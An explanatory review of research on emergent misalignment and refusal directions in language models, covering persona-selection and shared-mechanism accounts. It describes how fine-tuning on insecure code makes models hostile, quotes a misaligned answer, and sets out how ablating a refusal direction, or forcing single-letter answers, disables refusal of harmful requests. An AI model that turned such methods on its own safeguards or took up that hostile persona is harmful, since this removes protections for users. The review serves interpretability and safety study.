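# Refusal directions and shared safety circuits as an explanation of why language model traits change together

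## Two explanations of why traits change together, and how to tell them apart

Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model starts giving broadly harmful or hostile answers after further training on a narrow set of bad examples from an unrelated field. In 2025, in the case that gave the phenomenon its name, Jan Betley and colleagues took models that already behaved as courteous assistants and trained them on programming answers with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the models also began praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, quotes one answer to a user who asked for a single wish: "I wish I could kill humans who are dangerous to me".

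This is an extreme instance of correlated behaviour change, in which a change aimed at one trait also shifts several others. One of the two main explanations is mechanical. It holds that the traits all depend on the same internal direction or the same few components, so training that changes one trait also changes the rest. The other is that training changes which character the model enacts, and a new character brings its whole set of traits. A developer might address the first cause by protecting the shared component during fine-tuning, but addressing the second requires asking what each training example implies about the sort of person who would write it.

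### How models learn, and what there is to measure inside them

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of books, web pages, code and conversations, which produces a base model. In post-training, the developer trains the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing good replies and discouraging bad ones. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline requests in certain harm categories, such as cybercrime or hate speech. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller dataset, and narrow fine-tuning uses data from a single task or domain.

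Nearly all current language models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and process them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the open model that Nadaf studied, this vector has 5,120 entries and passes through 48 layers.

A direction is a unit vector in the residual stream. If *h* is the model's activation at some token and *r* is a direction, the dot product *r·h* measures how far the activation extends along *r*. Researchers can also change that quantity while the model runs:

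- directional ablation removes it, replacing *h* with *h* − (*r·h*)*r*
- steering adds to it, replacing *h* with *h* + *αr*, where *α* sets the strength

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. The components may be attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens), individual neurons, or SAE features (the sparse, often interpretable pieces into which a sparse autoencoder splits an activation). A direction, unlike a circuit, is something that many components can write to and read from, so two behaviours might share a direction while different attention heads write to it.

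### The persona-selection account

Marks, Lindsey and Olah gave the fullest statement of the character explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay published on Anthropic's alignment blog in February 2026. They aim to name the idea and collect the evidence for it, and do not claim that it is new. They argue that a base model has to represent characters in order to predict text. For example, to continue a story in which a man is asked to recommend a former colleague for a job he wants himself, the model needs some representation of what he wants and what he is hiding. Over a whole corpus, the model learns many such personas, including real people, fictional characters and fictional machines. In their account, post-training then selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

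The more formal version treats post-training as updating on evidence. The model begins with a spread of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training example pairs an input *x* with an output *y*. Hypotheses on which the Assistant would answer *x* with *y* gain weight, and the others lose it. In the notation of Bayes' rule:

P(persona | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, persona) × P(persona)

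Marks and colleagues think it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning literally is this calculation, but the formula shows how to derive predictions from the account. For any training example, one asks what sort of character would give that answer. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code unasked might be malicious, subversive, or habitually sarcastic. Training on such code raises the weight of all those traits, which then show up in conversations about other things. The same reasoning explains why the effect largely disappears when the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, since writing nearly the same code on request is no longer evidence of malice.

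The account also covers cases unrelated to safety. Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to use archaic names for birds may also state that the United States has 38 states, as though it were writing in the nineteenth century. A mechanism for refusing harmful requests doesn't explain that. The mechanical explanation would need a second shared direction for historical period, and perhaps another for each new case.

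This explanation could also have fit the opposite result, though. Much insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so if the fine-tuned models had stayed friendly, a supporter could have pointed to those programmers. The best reply is that each fine-tuned model should be compared with the same model before fine-tuning. Training should shift the model toward malice as long as a malicious writer is more likely than a decent one to produce these particular examples, many of which look gratuitous. This answers the objection about base rates, but the explanation still came after the result and did not predict it.

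The account also doesn't specify how unified the new character will be. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) gave a model fine-tuned on insecure code descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it more closely resembled. It chose the aligned one every time, despite its record of harmful answers. This seems to count against a single malicious persona, although a lying persona would give the same answer. The result doesn't contradict Marks and colleagues, who proposed a distribution over personas that context can shift rather than a single coherent persona.

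### What the account leaves open

Marks and colleagues say that the Assistant may not explain everything a model does, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and any goals the model shows belong to the simulated character. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own and only playacts the Assistant. In an intermediate view, a simple routing mechanism selects which persona to run.

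Even the operating-system view allows for small additions. A developer who trains a model never to produce sexual content might, in effect, install a content filter on every character's words. This is the essay's most important concession for the present question, because refusal training could plausibly build such a filter. Two observations in the essay point that way. First, most features carry over from before post-training to after it, and in one study under 1% were new, but the new ones often relate to refusal. Second, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the opening of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no dialogue and no Assistant in the text, it always changes the subject. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, but a filter would explain this observation equally well. Refusal looks like the behaviour for which the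 persona-selection account is least secure.

They also caution that the interpretability evidence may be biased. Researchers keep finding that post-trained models reuse representations from pretraining, which favours the persona account. But reused representations may simply be easier to interpret than ones the model learned from scratch in post-training. If so, researchers would find the reused ones more often, and the evidence would overstate the support for the persona account.

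Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, adds that longer and more intensive post-training might make future models less persona-like, since models learn to simulate personas in pretraining. Post-training already grew substantially during 2025.

### The shared-mechanism account, strong and weak

No single paper sets out the mechanical explanation. In its strong form, it holds that the direction controlling refusal also carries the other traits. It starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that each chat model they studied had a single direction in its residual stream that controlled refusal. Removing this direction disabled refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. If the model also relies on this direction to avoid insulting users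 or leaving security holes in their code, then training on insecure code would suppress the direction, because it opposes the answers that training rewards. The other forms of good conduct would weaken as a result.

The main strength of this version is that it makes sharp predictions. But it relies on one vector to explain a lot, and refusal may involve more than one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad et al., 2026) found that different kinds of refusal have geometrically distinct directions, although steering along them has much the same effect.

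The weak form requires only that some shared direction or circuit connects the traits. Giordani gives an example in which training on insecure code erodes a general alignment mechanism that earlier training had installed. Giordani compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter coding model: the base model, the version tuned to follow instructions, and the version later trained on insecure code. Giordani used the average difference between the first two as an "alignment direction". Along this direction, the insecure-code model was close to the instruction-tuned model in early layers but moved back towards the base model in deeper layers. Giordani then tested whether instruction tuning had changed the model's response to insecure code and to toxic conversation in similar ways. The second-largest component of the change for code closely matched the largest component for toxic text.

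If both kinds of restraint depend on one direction, any damage to that direction will weaken both. But Giordani measured where the models differ without intervening on the direction, so the evidence is correlational. A more serious problem for erosion is that Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, observed emergent misalignment in models that had never had safety training and so had no installed safeguards to erode. The weak form is still possible, because the traits could depend on some other shared direction, but erosion cannot be the full explanation.

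Another version of the weak form concerns shared components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned one small model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. The same three attention heads ranked among the five most influential in all three models. This finding is about where the change happens in the network, and it doesn't establish what those heads compute.

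### Why both accounts can be true

If training makes a model act like a villain, its activations must differ in some way from those of the ordinary Assistant, and that difference could well be a direction. Wang and colleagues found roughly such a direction, an SAE feature they labelled a "toxic persona". Steering with it raises or lowers misalignment. Marks and colleagues cite the feature as evidence for persona selection, but it also supports the shared-mechanism explanation.

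So finding that one direction controls many traits does not count against the persona account. The shared-mechanism account becomes a rival only when someone can describe the mechanism and predict its effects without mentioning a character. A content filter would qualify, as would a signal that means "decline this request". Giordani's eroded direction is less clear-cut. The insecure-code dataset has a counterpart that presents the same code as teaching material, and Giordani found that the two datasets push the model's weights in different, sometimes opposing, directions. The proposed explanation is that the model picks up the intent behind the examples. Since intent has to belong to someone, this explanation already relies partly on the idea of a character. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adopt that idea fully in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, where they describe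 emergent misalignment as the acquisition of a character-level disposition. They stress that general capabilities survive the training, which is hard to explain if the training simply damages the model.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed attempt to explain why traits change together without appealing to characters. The researchers averaged the original model's activations on the fine-tuning prompts and measured how far each test prompt was from that average. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They grouped the prompts before correlating and reported the best layer, which makes the correlation look stronger, but the pattern held across many layers. In this explanation, the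 model learns to answer badly during fine-tuning, and the bad answers spread to prompts it represents as similar.

Li and colleagues also argue against the persona reading. When they told models to act evil, the correlation with distance averaged only −0.08, but it was −0.66 for one model and +0.69 for another. This comparison is evidence against the idea that models switch entirely to one evil persona. It is weaker evidence against the idea that models have a distribution over personas, because a prompt resembling the training data could then bring out the malicious ones more often. Their results also count against a universal misalignment direction. In one model, the directions from training on insecure code and on bad medical advice were close to perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about zero.

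At least one possibility fits neither account neatly. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning can degrade the representations a model uses to tell personas apart. When their fine-tuned models answered questionnaires in character, they gave more extreme ratings, and their answers varied more across repeats of the same role. In this explanation, personas matter, but training damages the model's ability to play them rather than shifting it to a new one.

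### Three tests

A **sufficiency** test checks whether changing the mechanism also changes the other traits. The researcher steers or ablates the candidate in an uncorrupted model and measures behaviour beyond the trait used to identify it. Any large enough disturbance will change how a model behaves, so the test needs a control that applies the same intervention to a random direction or component set of equal size. Nadaf got a positive result by extracting a small bundle of directions from an untouched model and adding it to the activations at increasing strengths. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same size produced none.

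If the mechanism is necessary, blocking it should stop the other traits from changing, but the result depends on when it is blocked. When Nadaf removed the same bundle throughout a fine-tune on bad data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, compared with 27.5% when a random bundle was removed. Removing it only afterwards, while the finished model was answering, eliminated about a third of the misalignment. The mechanism seems necessary for the misaligned disposition to form, but it accounts for only part of how that disposition is later expressed. Blocking can also remove too much. The model that stayed aligned also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, and Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed its ability to portray a bad character at all.

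One way to tell the two explanations apart is to ask whether what the mechanism represents makes sense without a character. Researchers can check which texts activate it, whether it existed before post-training, and which traits it changes. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text linked to the features that control misalignment, and repeatedly found stories of villains and domination. That favours the persona explanation, though perhaps less than it first appears, since a feature for harmful intent in general would also respond to stories about villains. The extraction method can also bias the answer. Nadaf found the bundle by presenting identical text as the words of a reckless speaker and then of a cautious one, so the method built in a contrast between speakers. Nadaf also used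 an instruction-tuned model, so it remains unclear whether the structure came from pretraining.

A behavioural version of the content test avoids some of these difficulties. Nadaf reasons that if a model infers what kind of author it is imitating, bad advice spread over several subjects should be stronger evidence of a bad author than the same amount on one subject. If broad misalignment is a by-product of optimisation, spreading the data should not increase it. Spreading the data over four subjects did increase Nadaf's main measure, the probability the model gives to misaligned answers. The judged answers did not reliably confirm this, and the effect changed sign on a fuller version of the measure that also counts the probability of aligned answers.

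The predictions of the two accounts are as follows.

| Test | Persona selection | Shared mechanism, strong form | Shared mechanism, weak form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Moving a persona representation shifts many traits, in a pattern that fits the character. Moving refusal shifts the rest only if it changes the character. | Moving the refusal direction shifts the other traits. | Moving some shared direction or circuit shifts them; the refusal direction may not. |
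| Necessity | Blocking the new persona's representation during fine-tuning keeps the other traits in place. | Protecting the refusal direction keeps them in place. | Protecting the shared direction or circuit keeps them in place. |
| Content | The mechanism represents a kind of character, usually one known from pretraining. | The mechanism represents something like "decline this request". | The mechanism represents something definable without a character, such as general harmfulness. |

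The sufficiency and necessity tests can refute the strong form without the content test. If a model without its refusal direction helps with harmful requests but stays civil and honest otherwise, those other traits do not depend on the refusal direction. Neither test can distinguish persona selection from the weak form, because a direction that encodes a character would pass both. Distinguishing them requires the content test, where researchers are most able to read the answer they expect into the results.

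## Finding a refusal direction and testing that it controls refusal

Before testing whether a model's other traits depend on its refusal direction, a researcher has to find that direction and confirm that it controls refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published the usual method in 2024. It requires two lists of prompts, access to the model's activations and a way to count refusals.

### Extracting the direction

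Arditi and colleagues took harmful instructions from several public test sets and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. They used 128 prompts of each kind for training and 32 of each for validation. They used the training prompts only to compute averages and did not change the model's weights.

A chat model's template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the assistant's reply begins. Arditi and colleagues read the activations at these post-instruction tokens, when the model has processed the whole request but has not started to answer. The tokens are the same for every prompt, so any difference in a token's activations between prompts must come from the text before it.

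For each layer and each post-instruction token, they averaged the activations over the harmful training prompts to get *μ* and over the harmless ones to get *ν*. The difference-in-means vector and its unit vector are then:

*d* = *μ* − *ν*

*r* = *d* / ‖*d*‖

The vector *d* gives both the distance between the two averages and the direction from one to the other. The unit vector *r* gives only the direction.

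This produces one candidate for every combination of layer and token. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, which would make 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues chose among the candidates by trying each one on the validation prompts. Writing out full replies for every candidate would be slow, so they looked at the probability the model gave to typical first words of a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They picked the candidate whose ablation lowered this probability most on harmful prompts, subject to three conditions:

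- adding the candidate had to make refusal likely on harmless prompts
- ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged
- it had to come from the first 80% of the layers

The last condition excludes directions so close to the output that removing them might simply stop the model from producing the word "I".

Activation addition replaces *h* with *h* + *d* at every token, but only in the layer that *d* came from. Directional ablation removes the part of *h* along *r* at every token and in every layer. This difference makes sense because an added vector stays in the residual stream for later layers to read, but if the part along *r* were removed only once, a later layer could write it back.

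### A worked example

Suppose, in a three-dimensional example with invented numbers, that activations average *μ* = (4, 3, 1) on harmful prompts and *ν* = (1, −1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is *d* = *μ* − *ν* = (3, 4, 0). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by it gives the unit vector *r* = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

Suppose a harmful prompt has the activation *h* = (5, 5, 2). Its component along *r* is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Ablation subtracts 7*r* = (4.2, 5.6, 0), which gives (0.8, −0.6, 2). The dot product of this vector with *r* is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing remains along *r*. The third entry is still 2 because ablation doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to *r*.

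For addition, suppose a harmless prompt has the activation (2, −1, 3), whose component along *r* is 0.4. Adding *d* gives (5, 3, 3), whose component along *r* is 5.4, slightly above the average of 4.8 for harmful prompts.

Ablation sets every prompt's component along *r* to zero rather than to the harmless average. In this example the harmless average is −0.2, so ablation would hardly move harmless prompts. In a real model that average could be far from zero, and ablation would then disturb harmless prompts too. The second selection condition guards against this.

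### Results in thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues applied the method to 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They tested ablation on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public set of requests that models should decline, and gave each reply a refusal score and a safety score. The refusal score shows whether the reply contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The safety score shows whether a separate classifier model judges the reply to be free of harmful content. Both are useful because a rambling reply that doesn't answer the request is neither a refusal nor harmful.

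Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions. Ablation sharply lowered both scores, so the models were giving harmful answers, not just leaving out the apology. Arditi and colleagues also tested the reverse by adding the vector while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, and the models began refusing them. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, one model replied that the request was inappropriate and that yoga could be dangerous.

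The second test matters because many kinds of damage might stop a model from refusing, so ablation alone doesn't show that the vector controls refusal. Damage wouldn't explain why adding the same vector makes the model fluently refuse to discuss yoga.

Arditi and colleagues report one refusal score and one safety score per model for the 100 harmful instructions, with no breakdown by harm category. This limits the support their results give to the claim that one direction controls every kind of refusal. JailbreakBench has ten categories with ten instructions in each. If a model still refused everything in one category after ablation and nothing in the other nine, its refusal score would be 0.10, which would look like almost complete success. The training prompts also mix categories, so the extracted direction is an average over many kinds of harm.

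### What the two interventions establish

Together, the interventions show that moving a model's activations along one direction changes whether it refuses. This causal evidence is enough to make the direction useful in further experiments.

Finding one direction that controls refusal doesn't show that the model has only one. The selection procedure keeps the best candidate and discards the rest, some of which might work nearly as well. Later researchers have found both multi-dimensional cones of refusal directions and directions specific to certain categories.

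It also doesn't show what the direction represents. The harmful and harmless prompts differ in how dangerous the request is, what sort of person would make it, and whether the model is about to refuse. Subtracting the averages picks up all three differences. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" only to describe what the vector does, and allow that it might represent harm or danger, or nothing with a simple name. The yoga reply seems to favour harm, since the model called yoga dangerous as well as declining to discuss it, but a model that has started a refusal usually goes on to give a reason, and the usual reason is danger.

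*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* more cautiously treats steering and ablation as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, not as proof that refusal ordinarily depends on it. This caution applies most to adding a vector, because a large one may put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce, while ablation only removes something already there.

Ablation is therefore best understood as measuring how much less a model refuses when researchers remove one component of its activations. The result depends on the test conditions, and researchers have since varied three of them: the language of the request, whether the model reasons before answering, and the requested form of answer.

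### The same direction in other languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a direction extracted from English prompts also controls refusal in other languages. They translated the prompts into 13 other languages, including Arabic, Korean, Thai and Yoruba, and ablated the English direction while models from four families answered 572 harmful requests in each language. Compliance rose substantially in every language, whereas a direction that tracked only English wording should have had little effect outside English.

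Ablation also works with refusal directions taken from languages other than English. In three models, ablating a direction extracted from German, Chinese or Thai prompts raised compliance to around 90% or higher in every language where the model normally refuses reliably. The directions from different languages are close to parallel, which explains why they are interchangeable.

Yoruba is the exception. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English. Wang and colleagues conclude that the direction transfers only between languages in which the model already refuses reliably. But in Gemma 2 9B, ablating the English direction raised compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, and adding it lowered compliance to 28%, so the direction has some control over refusal in Yoruba too. Harmful requests in Yoruba do not seem to reliably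 move the model's activations along the direction.

Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for weak refusal in non-English languages generally. They measured how cleanly the activations for harmful and harmless prompts separate, using the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups are compact and far apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.32 for the four other languages. This fits the idea that the model is worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in those languages. But Yoruba scored higher than German, even though the model refuses far more reliably in German, so the score is at best a rough guide to how safe a model is in a given language.

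These findings make it more likely that the direction represents something fairly abstract rather than a set of English phrases. They provide no evidence on whether it covers every harm category, because the translated requests contain the same mixture of harms in each language, and Wang and colleagues again give one compliance rate for the whole mixture.

### Models that reason before they answer

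The chat models in the 2024 experiments had to start refusing or answering from their first word. Before replying, a reasoning model writes out its working in a chain of thought, which may run to many sentences. Whether it refuses could be determined before, during or after the chain of thought.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether four open models decide to refuse before they begin reasoning. For each prompt they generated five chains of thought, and for each chain of thought five final answers. They scored answers from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance and measured how much the scores varied. The scores depended heavily on which chain of thought the model wrote, which suggests that it had not settled the matter before it began reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fixing the chain of thought reduced the average standard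 deviation from 0.212 to 0.108. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 0.045 to 0.003.

For some prompts, the first sentence of the DeepSeek model's reasoning determined whether it complied or refused. In response to one request, the model complied almost every time its reasoning began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" and refused every time it began "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". In most of the examples that Yamaguchi and colleagues print, openings that describe another person's request similarly tend to end in refusal, while those that take up the task in the first person more often end in compliance. This roughly fits the persona-selection account, since the two openings suggest speakers with different relations to the crime. But Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the model inherited associations between certain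 phrases and outcomes from the larger model whose reasoning it learned to imitate. A second model trained to imitate the same larger model responded to the openings in much the same way.

They then looked for refusal directions, but changed the method to compare requests that a model consistently refused with requests it consistently answered, rather than harmful prompts with harmless ones. All the requests came from a pool of harmful and borderline material, so the resulting direction should have more to do with refusal and less with the general difference between harmful and harmless topics. They extracted one direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought, and ablated each in turn. The table gives average compliance scores on 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse.

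| Model | End-of-prompt direction ablated | Chain-of-thought direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Ablation works in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Removing the chain-of-thought direction also typically lowered performance on mathematics, science and reasoning tests by 5 to 30% of its original level. The two directions in each model generally have a low cosine similarity, which suggests that refusal in these models involves more than one direction.

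GPT-OSS-20B is the most doubtful case. Ablating the end-of-prompt direction left about 40% of its outputs unfinished, though almost all the finished ones scored high for compliance. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a much weaker effect in the same model. On a varied set of new requests, ablating an end-of-prompt direction produced a coherent answer in only 4% of the cases the model had refused. Ablating a direction averaged over the chain of thought removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the output incoherent. Different prompts and a stricter test of coherence may explain part of the disagreement, but it still seems unsafe to assume that any single direction cleanly controls refusal in GPT-OSS-20B.

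Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, help to explain why reasoning gets in the way. They steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refuses, and varied what happened to the chain of thought:

- With the original chain of thought kept in place, steering produced compliance in 39% of cases.
- With no chain of thought at all, it produced compliance in 70%.
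- When the model wrote a new chain of thought while under steering, compliance reached 94%.
- When they gave the model that new chain of thought and switched steering off, compliance was 48%.

This probably happens because a chain of thought stores part of the decision as text. Steering changes the model's activations but doesn't erase the words already written, which remain in the model's input as it generates the answer. If those words include reasons to refuse, they work against the steering. Yang and colleagues tested only one model and didn't check which parts of the reasoning had this effect.

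Differences in the interventions, prompts and scoring may explain why their 94% looks inconsistent with the score of 0.29 that Yamaguchi and colleagues got from an end-of-prompt direction in the same model. Ablation stops at zero, whereas steering can push activations past zero and towards the harmless side.

This complicates any test of whether refusal shares a mechanism with other traits. If steering a reasoning model away from refusal also makes it ruder or less honest, the traits might depend on the same direction. But steering also changes the model's chain of thought, and the new text alone could change the other traits. Keeping the chain of thought fixed, as Yang and colleagues did in their first condition, would help separate the two possibilities.

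Refusals are also harder to count in reasoning models. Yang and colleagues labelled 50 replies by hand and found that a search for stock phrases detected only 36% of the refusals, while a classifier model detected 84%. A researcher who relied on stock phrases would therefore mistake many refusals for compliance and overestimate the effect of ablation.

### When the answer must be a single letter

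Refusal also depends on the form of the answer requested. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Each question was asked twice, once with four options and an instruction to reply with a letter, and once as an open question. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions they usually refused in the open form, and they answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones they never refused.

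Here the researchers used the refusal direction mainly for measurement. In Llama-3.1-8B, they computed the cosine similarity between the direction and the model's activations just before it answered. For questions that the model usually refused, the similarity was about 0.11 to 0.12 in the open form and less than 0.04 in the multiple-choice form. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and plainly harmful ones about 0.34. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, but the result was weak and came from few refused questions.

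Epifantsev and colleagues traced the effect to the instruction to reply with only a letter, which cut the probability of a refusal's opening word in Llama-3.1-8B from about 0.5 to 0.05. Presenting the question as multiple choice without that instruction had far less effect. When they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters, the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling ten random heads in the same layers changed almost nothing, so the increase was specific to those heads, but it was small and didn't appear in Qwen3-8B.

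This makes it harder to interpret the refusal direction as a simple detector of dangerous subjects, since both versions of a question have the same subject. In Llama-3.1-8B, at least, the direction seems to track whether the model is about to refuse. The low similarity could cause the model's failure to refuse, but it could also result from the model committing to a letter. Either way, researchers need to be careful if they measure refusal with open questions and honesty or hostility with multiple-choice ones, because the refusal direction is active to very different degrees in the two formats.

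## Checking whether one direction serves every kind of refusal

Arditi and colleagues mixed many harms together, so their results don't show whether a model refuses to write hate speech in the same way it refuses to help with a burglary. Models also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a question leaves out essential information. Joad and colleagues compare these cases most directly in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, where they look for a separate direction for each kind of refusal.

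### Eleven refusal directions

Joad and colleagues assembled 11 sets of prompts from four public benchmarks:

- six sets of requests that models decline on grounds of safety or policy, covering hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice and two general collections of harmful requests
- two sets that ask for something the model can't do, either because it lacks the ability (transcribing audio, say) or because the request treats it as a person
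- two sets of questions that are incomplete or have no determinate answer
- one set from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar

For each set, they computed a difference-in-means direction in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat, using 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. They report the similarities between directions for Gemma. A typical pair has a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The hate-speech and crime directions are nearly parallel, at 0.92. The XSTest direction and the one for incomplete questions are close to perpendicular, at −0.06. The directions fall into two loose groups, one for harmful content and one for requests that the model can't sensibly answer.

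Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences. When Joad and colleagues rebuilt a category's direction from fresh prompts, the versions had an average cosine of at least 0.97. Subject matter doesn't explain them either, since the categories overlap heavily in topic, with politics and law appearing in all 11 sets. The typical cosine may even overstate the similarity, because ten of the 11 sets share one pool of harmless prompts, and any peculiarity of that pool affects all ten directions.

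### Adding each direction

Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the models answered 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. They had chosen the prompts so that each unsteered model would refuse half of each kind. At the strengths they report, almost every direction made the models refuse almost everything. In Gemma, refusal rose to between 92% and 100% for harmful prompts and to between 93% and 100% for harmless ones. The exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which had almost no effect in Qwen and only a moderate one in Llama.

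Differences between the directions are hard to see when the strength is high enough that the model refuses everything. At a lower strength, Gemma refused 47% of harmless prompts with the incomplete-question direction and 100% with the hate-speech or crime direction. According to an appendix, the directions' results differ at moderate strength and become nearly identical at high strength. So all the directions push the model towards refusal, but some have a larger effect at the same strength.

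The directions also change the reason a model gives for refusing. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person, all 25 of its refusals cited its own limitations, even though the requests it was refusing were harmful. Asked how to rob an old lady, it replied that it was "not capable of stealing money". The hate-speech and crime directions mostly produced refusals that cited harm, law or ethics. This pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the direction from requests that treat the model as a person most often produced ordinary safety refusals.

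One test of whether the directions track the reason for refusing used safety prompts rewritten to keep their topics but ask for something the model couldn't do. The rebuilt direction raised the number of refusals citing Gemma's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites that made the opposite change had small effects, and two others had none, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

### A shared core of features

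Different directions may have similar effects because different kinds of refusal involve many of the same SAE features. For each prompt set, Joad and colleagues ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Steering with the average of the top ten features raised refusal much as the original directions had, while random groups of ten had a much weaker effect. In the three Gemma layers they examined, any two prompt sets shared between 731 and 977 of their top 1,000 features. Joad and colleagues describe a shared core with a tail of specialised features, such as ones for harassment or for requests to predict exact future events.

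The overlap may exaggerate the size of the core. All 11 lists together contain only about 1,200 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features, so few features may ever be active at the examined token. The shared features also lack a fixed meaning. GPT-4 labelled them from the prompts that activated them most. It linked feature 550 to harmful public messages when it saw the full dataset, but to requests for unsupported media when it saw only capability prompts. A feature that responds to both could represent "decline this request", or it could just be hard to interpret.

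### Removing each direction

The ablation results are harder to interpret. The table gives the percentage of refused prompts that each model stopped refusing after Joad and colleagues removed a direction.

| Source of the direction | Qwen-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Help with crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| General safety prompts from WildGuardMix | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
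| Equal numbers from all 11 sets, average of five attempts | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Short questions the model refused plainly, from mixed sources, average of five attempts | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |
| Curated prompts from WildGuardMix alone | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |

According to the main text, a direction mixed evenly from all 11 sets reverses 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. It concludes that directions from a single source transfer poorly, while a mixed one generalises. But the appendices show that the Qwen figure comes from a single source, the curated WildGuardMix prompts, and that the Llama and Gemma figures are the best of five attempts with the short-question recipe. Mixing the sets evenly does much worse, so variety of sources doesn't seem to be what makes a direction effective.

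In a second conflict, Joad and colleagues report that removing "the safety direction" nearly eliminates Gemma's refusals of harmful requests, yet the general-safety direction in the table reverses only 1.8% of refusals. They don't say which safety direction they removed. It could plausibly be the curated one, which reverses 95.7% of Gemma's refusals of harmful content. However, that direction reverses only 25% of the other refusals, whereas the reported results imply 55% to 66%. It's also unclear why the curated and general-safety directions behave so differently, since both come from 32 harmful prompts in the same dataset and fresh samples from that dataset normally give almost the same direction.

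The low figures for single-source directions are therefore poor evidence that each category has its own mechanism. In Gemma, the hate-speech direction reversed only one refusal of harmful content. It failed even on hate speech, so we can learn little about transfer from its failure on other categories.

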